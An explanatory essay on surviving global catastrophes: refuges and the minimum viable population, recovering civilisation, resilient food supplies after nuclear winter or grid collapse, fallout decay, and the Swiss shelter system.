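Here *k* is a constant, and *α* measures how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Hanson uses *α* = 0.41 for wars, so a war that kills ten times as many people is only about 2.6 times rarer. If the pattern held for the largest wars, they would account for most of the expected deaths.

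Nobody knows how the curve behaves when a disaster kills almost everyone. Hanson considers two possibilities. If a disaster's strength alone determined who died, it would nearly always leave either a large population or nobody, and a refuge would make little difference. But people differ in remoteness, health and stored food, so a disaster might leave only a few alive. In Hanson's example of the second possibility, the yearly chance of an event that kills everyone is less than one in 3 million, while the chance of one that leaves fewer than 100 people is one in 500,000.

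Hanson assumes that humanity needs at least 100 survivors living close together to avoid extinction. On that assumption, more than four-fifths of the extinction risk in his example comes from disasters that leave some people alive, but too few. In those cases, a refuge could keep enough people alive for humanity to recover. The figures are not forecasts, because Hanson extended a curve for past wars to disasters far larger than any on record, and he calls the analysis "very crude".

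The philosopher Karim Jebari argues for a refuge without assuming which disaster will come. In *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy* (2014), he points out that engineers expect complex systems to fail in ways they have not predicted, so they add safety barriers, each able to prevent the worst outcome alone and unlikely to fail for the same reason as the others. A lifeboat, for example, is useful whether a ship hits a rock or catches fire. Jebari proposes an isolated underground refuge as a similar barrier against extinction. About 150 people would live in it at all times, with new occupants arriving every year or so. Constant occupation matters because people who entered only after an alarm might already be infected but not yet ill.

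### How small a group could last

Estimates of the smallest group that could repopulate the Earth range from under 100 people to tens of thousands. Some of the most detailed modelling comes from researchers planning voyages to other stars, whose crews would resemble the population of a sealed refuge. *Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) simulated a 6,300-year journey with infertility, accidents and a disaster that struck 30 per cent of the crew. Crews that started with 98 people survived in every simulation. When crews started with 25 couples and inbreeding was completely banned, about half died out.

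These results depend on strict rules about who could have children and when. The successful crews had more children when numbers were low and stopped when the ship was nearly full. When women had an average of two children regardless of how many people were aboard, a crew of 150 died out after about a tenth of the journey, and even a crew of 14,000 lasted only about 1,300 years. An average of two children per woman is too few to replace a population in which some people are infertile or die young. A real community might also refuse to follow such strict rules.

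Chance is another danger for a small group, since one generation might have very few girls, or several women might have no children. *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* (Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues, 2025) simulated the descendants of a single woman and found that women would need about 2.7 children each to avoid eventual extinction, compared with the usual replacement figure of 2.1. At 2.1, only 6 of 100 family lines survived and grew.

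A refuge would begin with many family lines. If 50 women each founded one, and each line had an independent 6 per cent chance of lasting, the chance that at least one survived would be about 95 per cent. The lines could also intermarry, which would improve the odds. But this calculation leaves out famines and epidemics, which could strike all the lines at once.

Inbreeding may be less dangerous than people often assume. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, a study of why Neanderthals died out, modelled starting populations of 50 to 5,000 and found that inbreeding threatened only those of 50. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction, cites today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers still grew rapidly.

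Other researchers favour much larger groups. *World ships* (2020), a review of plans for interstellar travel, calls estimates below 300 people "likely low" and considers 14,000 or more reasonable. In *HERITAGE* (2017), a simulated crew of about that size survived a severe disaster on a 200-year journey. *Living on the edge*, another Neanderthal study, counts any population below 5,000 as extinct. This threshold is an assumption borrowed from ecology, so the study cannot show that a smaller group would die out.

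A refuge for 100 to 150 people would therefore have little margin for error. Hanson and Jebari both suggest storing sperm or fertilised eggs to add genetic diversity, but these could not replace a doctor who dies in an accident. Hanson thinks humanity might need many thousands of survivors if they were scattered, because people who cannot reach one another cannot have children together.

### What survivors would need in order to rebuild

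A hundred people could not run an industrial society, and Hanson doubts that they could even sustain a farming one. Their machines would soon break, and most of their books would describe techniques they could not use. They might have to hunt and gather until there were enough of them to farm, and then farm until there were enough to return to industry. Hanson estimates that they could regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. He would fill a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, and supply the tools they use.

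Jebari would send survivors out with solar cells, equipment for growing food without soil, and manuals for making basic goods. People have already used most of the easily reached coal and oil, so Jebari fears that a second industrial revolution would be much harder than the first. Hanson expects this to matter little, because past growth does not seem to have depended much on natural resources. For a group of 150, Hanson's choice of supplies is more convincing. Solar cells might power the settlement for decades, but a group that small could not make new ones.

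Practical skills can matter more than supplies. Rodriguez cites the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 well-equipped explorers became stranded in the Arctic and died because they did not know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. By contrast, between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, many of whom could feed themselves if modern supply systems failed.

A later draft by Rodriguez, which draws on Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*, describes what a recovering farming society would need. Survivors could take seeds from vaults, fertilise fields with manure, wood ash and crushed bones, and rotate their crops. With good tools and a suitable climate, each farm worker could support five other people. So 25 farm workers could feed a settlement of 150, leaving the other adults free to make tools, treat the sick and teach.

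Survivors would also need institutions they trusted. Hanson gives the example of a judge who would normally refuse a bribe but accepts one when the judge's life is at stake. Others then expect thieves to go unpunished, so they stop investing in anything a thief could take. Ladish (2020) argues that state efforts would help recovery more than information archives would, because individuals lack the resources and infrastructure to rebuild alone.

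Past collapses give only limited guidance. The Maya abandoned cities during a century of reduced rain, despite their long experience with irrigation and drought. When the Roman Empire collapsed, people elsewhere went on farming, trading and working metal. After a global collapse, survivors might have no such neighbours to learn from or trade with.

People in several regions developed farming independently after the last ice age, so Rodriguez expects survivors' descendants to do so again if the climate allows. Industry is a harder case because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Some historians think the Roman Empire and Song-dynasty China came close to industrializing, while others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that encouraged invention.

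Rodriguez's best guess is that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, with a pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000. Ladish expects it to take between a few decades and a couple of centuries. Hanson's estimate is much longer, partly because it starts with about 100 foragers, whereas Rodriguez assumes survivors would have tools, books and some remembered skills. Rodriguez warns that parts of the draft are probably wrong. Rodriguez has also since come to think that permanent stagnation is more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

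### Calculating what a refuge adds

The amount by which a refuge reduces the risk of extinction is the product of three chances, each of which depends on the one before:

*reduction in risk = chance of the catastrophe × chance that the refuge survives it × chance that humanity then recovers with the refuge but would not have recovered without it*

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance this century of a war that causes a severe nuclear winter. A refuge has a 50 per cent chance of lasting through it, and there is a 1 per cent chance that humanity then recovers only because of the refuge. The refuge reduces the risk of extinction by:

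*0.10 × 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000*

All three figures are invented, and the last is probably generous. Rodriguez thinks extinction would be fairly unlikely even if a catastrophe left only 800,000 people alive, and would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. Survivors would live in many separate groups, and all of the groups would have to die out. If 8 million people lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had an independent 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of losing them all would be about one in 3,000. It would be higher if the groups shared a danger such as worldwide cold.

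A refuge would be much less likely to survive a hostile AI system, but one that did could be decisive because there might be no other survivors. With the same 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a refuge that had a one in 1,000 chance of surviving and then a 50 per cent chance of making the difference would reduce the chance of extinction by only one in 20,000.

### Which disasters leave a role for a refuge

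Beckstead describes building a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will be able to help civilisation recover when others could not do so alone. He asks whether the second and third conditions could be met if a given disaster happened, and sorts disasters into six classes. He does not estimate how likely each disaster is.

| Class of disaster | Examples | What a refuge could do |
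|---|---|---|
| Too destructive | Runaway AI, alien invasion | Very little, because the people inside would die too |
| Not destructive enough | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Very little, because enough people would survive outside |
| Lasting environmental damage | Climate change, supernovae | Very little, because the damage would outlast people's stay |
| Sole survivors | Engineered pandemics, cobalt bombs | Possibly shelter the last people alive |
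| Food crisis | Nuclear winter, asteroid impacts | Possibly keep a hidden group fed |
| Social collapse | Extreme wars or pandemics | Possibly keep skilled people and supplies together |

The case for a refuge would be strongest if its occupants were the only people left, but Beckstead finds just two disasters that might plausibly lead to this. One is a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread radioactive cobalt, which takes about five years to lose half its radioactivity. Nobody is publicly known to have built one, and spreading the cobalt evenly over the Earth would be very hard. The other is a pandemic engineered to kill everyone. To do that, it would have to reach more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples, although an attacker might try to infect them from aircraft.

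Many people would survive the explosions in a nuclear war, even in the countries attacked, so it does not belong in this class. Beckstead considers it under famine and social collapse instead.

During a famine, a refuge's stores would be tiny compared with the food in the world's granaries, livestock and fisheries. But if there were too little food and people shared it equally, all of them might starve, while a hidden group with its own supply could live. An armed group that seized a grain store and refused to share it might also survive.

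After a social collapse, many farmers and hunters outside the refuge would also have useful skills. The refuge might be unusual in having food and tools in one place with skilled people already used to working together. Beckstead considers isolation and this kind of coordination the most promising benefits of refuges.

Some groups already serve as unplanned refuges. In 2014 the United States had 59 nuclear submarines, each with a crew of over 100 who could stay underwater for more than 90 days. Switzerland reportedly had bunker space for its whole population. But very few women served on American submarines, and the Swiss bunkers held food for only four and a half months. Uncontacted peoples are isolated and already live without modern industry. A new refuge would have to offer something that none of these groups could.

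Beckstead strongly doubts that a refuge's occupants would be the only survivors of a disaster, and somewhat doubts that they would be crucial to recovery from famine or collapse. He suggests that stronger nuclear and biological security, or tests of emergency food production, would probably do more good than refuges, but does not argue this in detail.

Runaway AI is dismissed briefly, alongside alien invasion, on the grounds that such powerful enemies could easily destroy any survivors. That argument is persuasive if an AI system is hunting people, but AI could also cause other classes of disaster. A pathogen designed with AI's help might leave the people in a refuge as the sole survivors, and an attack on power grids could cause social collapse. Machines that boiled the oceans as their factories spread would do lasting environmental damage, leaving people in a refuge with nowhere to return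 to.

### How supporters of refuges can respond

Jebari's point about unforeseen disasters is hard to refute. Beckstead answers that a refuge would not help with most of the disasters people have thought of, so it probably would not help with most of the others either. This is a reasonable guess, but those disasters may not be representative. Jebari's argument, however, does not include an estimate of how often a refuge would help, so we cannot use it to decide how much to spend on one.

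A better reply is that disasters might happen together. Beckstead considers only one disaster at a time, reasoning that combinations are very unlikely if disasters are independent. But disasters might not be independent, since one can leave people less able to contain the next. Even so, a combination would have to be extreme before a refuge mattered. Two disasters that each left one person in 100 alive would leave about 820,000 of today's 8.2 billion people, more than Rodriguez thinks humanity would need. A third would leave about 8,200, and a refuge could then be important.

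Supporters can also argue that uncontacted peoples might keep the species alive without ever rebuilding an industrial civilisation. Beckstead accepts that helping to rebuild may be the most plausible way for a refuge to matter after a disaster that killed almost everyone else. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has argued that industrial society depended on particular scientific and commercial habits that might never have arisen outside Europe. If so, people in a refuge who already had those habits might be more likely to rebuild it, though they might still fail.

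Maher and Baum (2013), in *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe*, complained that researchers had concentrated on preventing catastrophes and neglected what would happen to survivors. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, argued for refuges completely cut off from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. Isolation would protect the occupants from both the disaster and other survivors, and seeds, tools and libraries would help them rebuild. The paper deals mainly with how to make a refuge work, so it does not answer Beckstead's doubts about how often one would be needed.

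Seth Baum later worked with the geographer Vanessa Adams on a much larger kind of refuge. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022), they studied China and Western Australia, which had kept COVID-19 infections low despite sharing land borders with other places. From March 2020 to January 2022, China had an estimated 1,358 cases per 100,000 people, compared with 98,556 in the United States. A refuge of this size would have its own farms, hospitals and factories, so Beckstead's objection that refuges contain too few people and supplies would apply much less. But a disease capable of causing extinction would be a much harder test than COVID-19, which killed only a small share of those it infected and during which both places could still trade with the rest of the world.

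### How much future generations count

Jebari compares the cost of a refuge with that of a large nuclear submarine, about 2 billion dollars, and argues that a refuge would be worth considering even at ten times that price. Suppose the refuge in the nuclear winter example costs 20 billion dollars and holds 150 people who would otherwise die. With a 10 per cent chance of the war and a 50 per cent chance that the refuge survives, it would save 7.5 lives on average, at about 2.7 billion dollars each. Governments could save far more people alive today by spending the money in many other ways.

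The calculation changes if it includes future people. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that losing all future generations would be a much greater tragedy than the deaths of 99 per cent of people alive, as 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* recounts. Jebari notes that if humanity lasted 10 million years, about the average for a successful mammal species, trillions of people could still be born. If that number were just one trillion, a one in 2,000 reduction in the risk of extinction would save 500 million future lives on average, at a cost of 40 dollars each.

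Some people reject this reasoning because they think only people who actually exist matter morally. On their view, someone who is never born loses nothing. Jebari replies that this is a minority position and that nobody can be sure which moral theory is right. If there is some chance that future lives count fully, the number at stake could justify the cost. But this reply means that people should act on the theory that counts the most lives, even if they think it is probably wrong.

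Very large numbers also make very small chances seem important. *Existential Risk* accepts this, arguing that even a small probability of existential catastrophe could matter a great deal in practice. But the same reasoning would support any project with a tiny chance of preventing extinction, however speculative. It also does not favour refuges over other projects. If another use of the 20 billion dollars would reduce the risk by one in 1,000, it would be twice as good as the refuge, whether the future held a billion people or a trillion.

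The estimate of a trillion lives also assumes that humanity would be fairly safe after it recovered. If the survivors' descendants faced a 1 per cent risk of extinction every century, they would last about 10,000 years on average, a thousandth of the 10 million years in Jebari's example. The expected number of future people would fall to about a billion, and the cost per life would rise from $40 to $40,000. That is still less than rich countries often spend to prevent a death, but the figure depends on the example's invented probabilities and on future lives being worth living.

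People who reject Parfit's argument may still want humanity to continue, perhaps because they hope their language, discoveries or descendants will last. That hope could justify spending something on a refuge, though far less than a calculation based on a trillion future lives would.

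## Feeding people when normal farming fails

After a nuclear war that darkened the sky, people could live for a while on stored food. *The largest crop production shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the world's stores would last just under a year if all production stopped, and about six months in Africa and parts of Asia. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) estimates about six months for the whole world. Stores are lowest just before a harvest, so if production stopped then, wheat could run out in two or three months.

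Most people would therefore survive only if they could produce food in new ways before the stores ran out. Any new production would also make the stores last longer:

*months until stores run out = months of food in store ÷ (1 − share of need met by new production)*

If a population has six months of food stored and new production meets 15 per cent of its needs, the stores last about seven months. They last a year if new production meets half of its needs, and two and a half years if it meets 80 per cent. A method that quickly yields a modest amount of food can therefore be worth more than one that yields much more only after the stores have run out.

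In *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) modelled this race month by month for ten years after the 150 Tg war, the worst case in the famine studies. Their model includes a delay before each new source of food becomes available. Most of the team works for ALLFED, the research organisation that Denkenberger co-founded.

### Making existing food go further

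Governments could start by rationing stored food so that some remained for the coldest years. Farmers would slaughter animals they could no longer feed, and people would dry, salt or can the meat. During the Second World War, Britain's poorest people ate better under rationing than before, although imported meat may also have helped.

People could also waste less food. About 13 per cent of the world's food is lost before it reaches consumers, and shops, restaurants and households waste another 19 per cent. Rivers and colleagues assume that food prices would triple and that this alone would cut waste from 24–29 per cent of production to 6–10 per cent. Many poor people could not afford food at those prices.

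Using animal feed and biofuel crops to feed people would save more food. Animals eat 36 per cent of the calories in the world's crops, and another 9 per cent goes into biofuel and other uses. A chicken eats about eight calories for each calorie of food it provides, and cattle eat more than 30. If people ate all these crops, the food available would rise by about 70 per cent, enough for up to 4 billion more people. The maize that the United States turned into ethanol in 2022 could have fed about 600 million people.

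People cannot digest the grass and hay that make up much of what cattle eat, and slaughterhouses might struggle to handle so many animals at once. Laws in the United States and elsewhere require fuel companies to use fixed volumes of biofuel, even after a bad harvest. In the basic version of the model, countries divert biofuel crops after six months and animal feed after a year. By then many stockpiles would be nearly empty, and in a severe nuclear winter little new maize would be growing to refill them. Rivers and colleagues warn that countries might not divert these crops sooner without laws prepared in advance, because selling grain for feed or fuel could remain profitable for months.

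### Growing food under a dim sky

Farmers in the tropics could plant potatoes, sugar beet, rapeseed and wheat, which tolerate cool weather. In the model, planting begins after two months, and the new crops start adding to the food supply eight months later. In the coldest year, these crops would raise the world's outdoor harvest from 11 to 17 per cent of normal. If trade continued, they would add about 350 kilocalories per person per day over the first four and a half years, a sixth of what a person needs.

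Farmers would need an enormous amount of seed and might have to take some of it from grain stored for eating. They would also have to grow unfamiliar crops, perhaps with too little fertiliser. Potatoes and canola yielded normally at tropical temperatures in the growth-chamber experiment, which supports the idea, but the experiment was tiny.

Seaweed could be ready sooner. Farmers grow it on ropes in the sea, and in the model they start building new farms after one month. Rivers and colleagues chose a red seaweed, *Gracilaria tikvahiae*, that grows fast and tolerates cold. They limited it to a tenth of people's calories because it is hard to digest and contains a lot of iodine, though boiling and washing can remove some of the iodine.

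Even that share would require building 2,100 square kilometres of new farms a day, using 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope. Factories made about 224 tonnes of rope a day in 2016. The world produces enough plastic but would lack the machines to twist it into rope. Rivers and colleagues point out that seaweed farms in the South China Sea grew from 0.13 hectares in 2000 to 1,500 hectares (15 square kilometres) in 2011, but builders would have to add 140 times that 2011 area every day.

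Simple greenhouses of plastic sheets on wooden frames would trap enough warmth to grow crops where the open air was too cold. In the model, construction begins after two months, and the greenhouses eventually cover up to 190 million hectares, compared with about 1.3 million hectares worldwide in 2019. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that greenhouses could meet about 30 per cent of the world's food needs after the first year, if factories could make enough plastic film. The film also blocks some light, and nobody knows whether crops would get enough under a very dark sky.

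### Making food in factories

Wood consists largely of cellulose, a chain of sugar molecules that people cannot digest. A factory can remove the lignin that binds the wood together and then break the cellulose into sugar. Rivers and colleagues assume that engineers would start converting paper mills after two months and eventually convert two-thirds of the world's capacity.

Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, calculates that existing American paper mills, breweries and ethanol plants could in principle make enough sugar to supply 52 per cent of the country's calories. Some sites might not be convertible, so Richards considers about three months' food a year more realistic. People also need protein, fat and vitamins, so in a diet of sugar and edible bacteria, sugar could provide only about a third of the calories.

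Companies already grow such bacteria in steel tanks, feeding them natural gas and drying them into a powder called single-cell protein, which they sell mainly as animal feed. The powder needs extra processing before people can eat it safely. The bacteria need no sunlight, but the factories are expensive and slow to build. For each tonne of food produced per year, building one costs more than seven times as much as converting an existing factory to make sugar.

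### How many people could eat

Rivers and colleagues found that, with no trade and no attempt to adapt, the world could meet only 15 per cent of its food needs after the 150 Tg war. The table shows the effect of adding more measures. Each figure is the share of people who could receive 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month if everyone else received nothing.

| Measures taken | Without food trade | With food trade |
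|---|---|---|
| Less waste, and some feed and biofuel crops diverted | 29% | 52% |
| The same, plus rationing and people fed before animals | 51% | 69% |
| The same, plus the new crops, seaweed, greenhouses and factory foods | 68% | 109% |

With every measure in place and trade continuing, there would be 9 per cent more food than everyone needed. Without trade, about 2.5 billion of the 7.7 billion people alive in 2020 would go unfed. Almost as many would go hungry if trade continued without the new foods, so preventing famine after the worst war would require both trade and the new foods.

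If trade continued, the new foods would supply 40 percentage points of the total. The world would fall just short of the food it needs if these foods supplied a quarter less than planned.

These results differ greatly from the forecast by Xia's team that more than 5 billion people would starve, although both teams used the same estimates of lost harvests. When Rivers and colleagues assumed no trade and no adaptation, their figure of 15 per cent was close to the 19 per cent that Xia's team found under similar assumptions. Their other results differ because they then assumed that people would save food for the coldest years, stop feeding grain to animals, produce different foods and resume trading.

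Neither team modelled wrecked ports, continued fighting or the collapse of banks. Rivers and colleagues say that they analysed a best-case response and that their figures are probably an upper limit on how many people would survive the famine.

The new foods matter most in the largest wars. By Xia's figures, diverting animal feed to people, sharing food equally and ending household waste could provide enough food if a war produced 47 Tg of soot or less. A government unsure how severe a nuclear winter would be therefore has good reason to plan first for diverting feed and keeping trade open.

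### If every crop in the United States died

Richards examined a more extreme loss of food to find the limits of what an industrial country could survive. In this scenario, every crop in the United States dies at once, none can grow again, and the country can neither fish nor import anything. Nobody has died in the disaster, and everything else still works, including the factories, gas pipelines and power stations.

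If the crops died in September, just before the maize and soybean harvests, US food stocks could last 21 to 22 months. That assumes strict rationing, much less waste and no grain for animals or fuel. If the loss came in December, after the harvests, the stocks could last almost 70 months. Few large countries store nearly as much food per person.

To replace farming with bacteria fed on natural gas, the country would need more than 700 plants, each producing 100,000 tonnes a year. They would cost about 530 billion dollars, or 1.9 per cent of a year's economic output, and use about 16 per cent of the country's natural gas and 6 per cent of its electricity. The equipment would take about 53 per cent of a year's stainless steel production.

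Construction time is the main difficulty. Working with an engineering company, Richards estimated that the first plant would normally take almost 50 months to build and start up, and later plants of the same design about 42. If officials waived permits and builders worked around the clock, those times might fall to 28.8 and 22.4 months. Even at that faster pace, a plant that reused an earlier design would open slightly after the stores ran out if the disaster happened in September. Fishing and wood sugar, if available, could stretch the stores to about 26 months, which is long enough to build a plant from an earlier design but not from a new one. After a December disaster, the stores could outlast even the normal construction time.

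Richards concludes that survival in the worst case "could be possible, but is by no means guaranteed". Industry has changed quickly before. One Ford car-parts plant produced 50,000 ventilators within five months of the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. But building 700 plants at once could cause shortages of parts and skilled workers that would not appear in a schedule for one plant. Completing one plant beforehand would teach engineers a lot and could save about six months.

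The study is more relevant to a disease that destroyed crops than to a nuclear war, in which the United States would probably lose many of the factories and workers it needed.

### Farming without electricity, fuel or fertiliser

Crops can also fail when sunlight is normal. A nuclear explosion high above the Earth, a severe solar storm, coordinated cyberattacks or a pandemic that kept people from work could disable power grids across much of the world. Factories would then stop making fertiliser and pesticides, refineries would stop making diesel, and electric pumps would stop watering fields.

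Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated how much food farmers could still grow. They compared yields around the world with local climate, soil, irrigation, machinery, nitrogen and pesticides, and fitted an equation of this form for each crop:

*ln(expected yield) = b₀ + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticides + b₃ × irrigation + b₄ × machinery + terms for climate and soil*

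Each *b* measures how strongly yields vary with one factor when the others stay the same. The team then removed the supplies that depend on industry and calculated the new yields. In the first year, farmers have enough diesel for their machines but only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides. After that they have none of these, and use cattle to pull ploughs and provide manure.

| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss in later years |
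|---|---|---|
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Soybeans do well at first because they take nitrogen from the air. African farmers, who use fewer industrial supplies, would lose about 26 per cent of their yield on average, while those in North America and Oceania would eventually lose almost 48 per cent. The real losses could be worse, because the estimates leave out modern crop varieties, for which the team had no suitable data. Unlike Iowa, places that farm without machines today also have people and animals used to the work.

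Even so, there might be nearly enough food in total. Rivers and colleagues estimate that the world's crops would meet 191 per cent of people's minimum needs if none went to animals or fuel. If 48 per cent of those crops were lost, the rest would still meet 99 per cent of those needs. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that moving food to cities might be harder than growing it. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport would keep running. Without it, people in cities could starve while nearby farms had grain.

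Most plans for feeding people through a nuclear winter would not work without power, because they need factories to run tanks, convert paper mills or make plastic film. Farmers would have to rely on manure, draft animals and crops that fix nitrogen. Researchers have also suggested running engines on gas made from wood, fitting sails to cargo ships and growing rapeseed to fuel tractors. A nuclear war could darken the sky and destroy the grid at the same time, leaving people with relocated crops, fishing and whatever seaweed they could farm with simple equipment.

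### Trade, war damage and untested methods

Trade might not survive long enough to help. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models both the 37 Tg war and a worldwide loss of infrastructure. Most countries lose at least half their food imports after the war, and 25 to 50 per cent after the loss of infrastructure. Australia would be the only major wheat exporter left after the war, so its government alone could effectively end the world's wheat trade.

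Those figures are a minimum because the model includes no export bans. In the model, a country that loses 30 per cent of its harvest exports 30 per cent less. Suppose a country normally grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 80 and exports 20. After the loss it has 70 tonnes, which is less than it normally eats, and its government would be under great pressure to export nothing.

Some governments banned rice exports in 2007–2008, and some banned food exports at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2008 a quarter of 77 countries surveyed by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) took steps to increase their food supply, according to *Adaptive Shock Compensation in the Multi-layer Network of Global Food Production* (2024). Such steps can reduce a country's own losses but also shift some of them to other countries. In its latest outlook,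 FAO (2026) calls world food supplies generally ample but warns of mounting risks and examines disruptions to exports from the Black Sea.

Rivers and colleagues accept that most food trade would probably stop unless governments had agreed beforehand to continue it. They argue that new foods would make such agreements easier to keep, because a government that expects to feed its own people has less reason to hoard. Coastal countries would soon have more seaweed than they could eat, and cold countries could trade seed for a share of later tropical harvests. These incentives are sensible, but a frightened government might not be willing to wait ten months for a harvest.

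War damage is a harder objection to answer. In the simulations without trade, factory foods help most in countries outside the tropics, where the ground freezes and few crops grow. These include the United States and Russia, which would be the main targets in the war the model assumes. Countries that escaped attack might still lack imported machinery. Supporters can reply that tropical farmers and seaweed growers need much less industry, though they would still need seed, rope and fertiliser.

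Nobody has tried to deploy any of these methods at the necessary speed and scale. García Martínez and colleagues call for trials of how quickly farmers could switch crops, builders could put up greenhouses, and slaughterhouses could process extra animals. Rivers and colleagues estimate that research and pilot plants would cost $30 million to $300 million, and their results with new foods assume that this work is already done. Much of the research comes from ALLFED, so independent groups need to check it.

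García Martínez and colleagues found little or no preparation anywhere for replacing food after a sudden loss of production. Research on individual countries shows what they could do. After a war that put 150 Tg of soot into the atmosphere, for example, Argentina could feed almost four times its population if it stopped using crops for meat and biofuel, but could not feed its own people if it carried on as usual. To act on such findings, officials would need legal powers to divert crops and agreements with trading partners. Rivers and colleagues want them to prepare plans like the existing ones for tsunamis and nuclear power station accidents.

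## Shelters, bunkers and sealed refuges

New food sources would help only people who survived the first weeks of a war. Outside the areas hit by blast and fire, the main danger in those weeks would be fallout, and thick enough walls could block most of its radiation. Living in a sealed refuge for years would be much harder, because the occupants would have to store or make everything they normally get from outside.

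### How fallout fades

According to FEMA's *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation*, a US manual for local officials, the most dangerous fallout particles from a ground burst are often the size of sand or table salt and land within a few hours, typically within tens of miles. Breathing them in is a small danger compared with the gamma rays they give off, which can travel hundreds of feet through air.

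The radiation weakens quickly, roughly according to this rule:

*dose rate after t hours = dose rate after one hour × t^(−1.2)*

The dose rate from fallout drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion. SCOPE's *Radiological Dose Assessments*, part of an international scientific review of nuclear war, gives the example of people outdoors receiving 1,000 rad an hour one hour after the explosion. (The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation.) The rate falls to 100 rad an hour after seven hours, about 10 after two days and about 1 after two weeks. The rule holds for about six months.

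Fallout decays more slowly as time passes after the explosion, so fallout that lands later fades more slowly on the ground. If it lands after one hour, the dose rate drops to about a forty-fifth of its initial level over the next day. If it lands after 24 hours, it is already much weaker, but the dose rate falls by only slightly more than half over the following day.

A shelter's protection factor is the dose a person would receive outdoors divided by the dose inside. In SCOPE's example, someone who stayed outdoors from the first hour to the end of the second week would absorb about 3,400 rad. FEMA classes doses above 800 rad as lethal and doses from 100 to 800 rad as harmful to lethal. The table applies typical protection factors to the same example.

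| Place | Protection factor | Dose over two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Ground floor of a wooden house | 3 | 1,150 rad |
| Basement of a house | 10 | 340 rad |
| US public shelter (Cold War minimum standard) | 40 | 86 rad |
| Middle of a large concrete building | 100 | 34 rad |

The example is severe but realistic. OTA mapped the fallout from a hypothetical one-megaton ground explosion in Detroit, and unprotected people in the worst area on its map would receive about 3,000 rad in a week.

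About two-thirds of the two-week fallout dose arrives in the first day. A person who spent an hour walking out of the area would absorb about 340 rad on the walk if they left two hours after the explosion, but only about 22 rad if they left a day after it. Buddemeier and Dillon (2024), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, therefore recommend early, adequate shelter followed by "informed evacuation", which means leaving once officials know where the fallout lies. The Center for Health Security's *Rad Resilient City Initiative*, a checklist for local governments, estimates that good protection from fallout could save tens of thousands of lives after a single explosion.

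After a war with hundreds of ground bursts, people might have no clean area to walk to, so they would have more reason to stay inside for the full two weeks. Radioactivity from a bombed nuclear power station would fade more slowly than the rule predicts. People leaving shelter might then face years of failed harvests.

### National shelter systems

Switzerland has the most complete system. *Switzerland trying to keep nuclear shelters up and running* (de Thier, 2026) reports about 370,000 shelters, some 5,000 of them public, with room for more than nine million people. That is roughly the whole population, although some inner cities and growing districts still have too few places.

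*Shelters for the population*, a guide from Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection, describes a standard shelter with a reinforced concrete shell, blast doors, an escape tunnel and a ventilation unit with a gas filter. The smallest shelters hold five people and the largest more than a thousand. Since 1987 the law has required bunk beds and dry toilets. It doesn't require food, but the government advises every household to keep a week's food and nine litres of water per person. Beckstead's older figure of four and a half months' food in Swiss bunkers therefore looks far too high today.

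People could stay in these shelters for weeks, but current plans assume repeated stays of a few hours to a few days. Owners have up to five days to make a shelter ready, which would be fast enough in a slowly worsening crisis but not if a false alarm started a war within an hour. Until a shelter is needed, its owner may use it as a cellar, playroom or archive. Schmitz (2026) reports in *Switzerland is a neutral nation but has more nuclear bunkers than any* that some shelters now house migrants.

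Many shelters are also old, and ventilation and filters need replacing after 40 years. In 2024, inspectors at an apartment block in the village of Bercher found a blast door that would not shut and an escape tunnel leading to a deep manhole with no ladder, according to VOA's *Switzerland plans revamp of Cold War-era nuclear bunker network*. They declared the shelter unusable and gave the owner a year to repair it.

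Swiss developers who don't build a shelter pay 1,400 francs per place into a fund for public shelters and repairs. The Swiss Times' *Federal Council wants to modernize ageing shelters due to wars* puts the money available at about 880 million francs. If a new place cost as much as the fee, this money would buy about 630,000 places, enough for 7 per cent of the population. The Federal Office for Civil Protection (2025) now also requires developers to build shelters or pay the fee for extensions, added storeys and conversions.

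Staffing and hospitals are also weak points. The Swiss civil defence service had 57,000 members in early 2025 against a target of 72,000, and Bluewin's *From 2026, all conscripts up to the age of 40* reports that the number could fall to 50,000 by 2030. The government let its protected wartime hospitals decline into storerooms, asylum housing and car parks. Crucitti (2026) reports in *Marode Bunker* that the government now plans to restore them for up to 1.5 billion francs.

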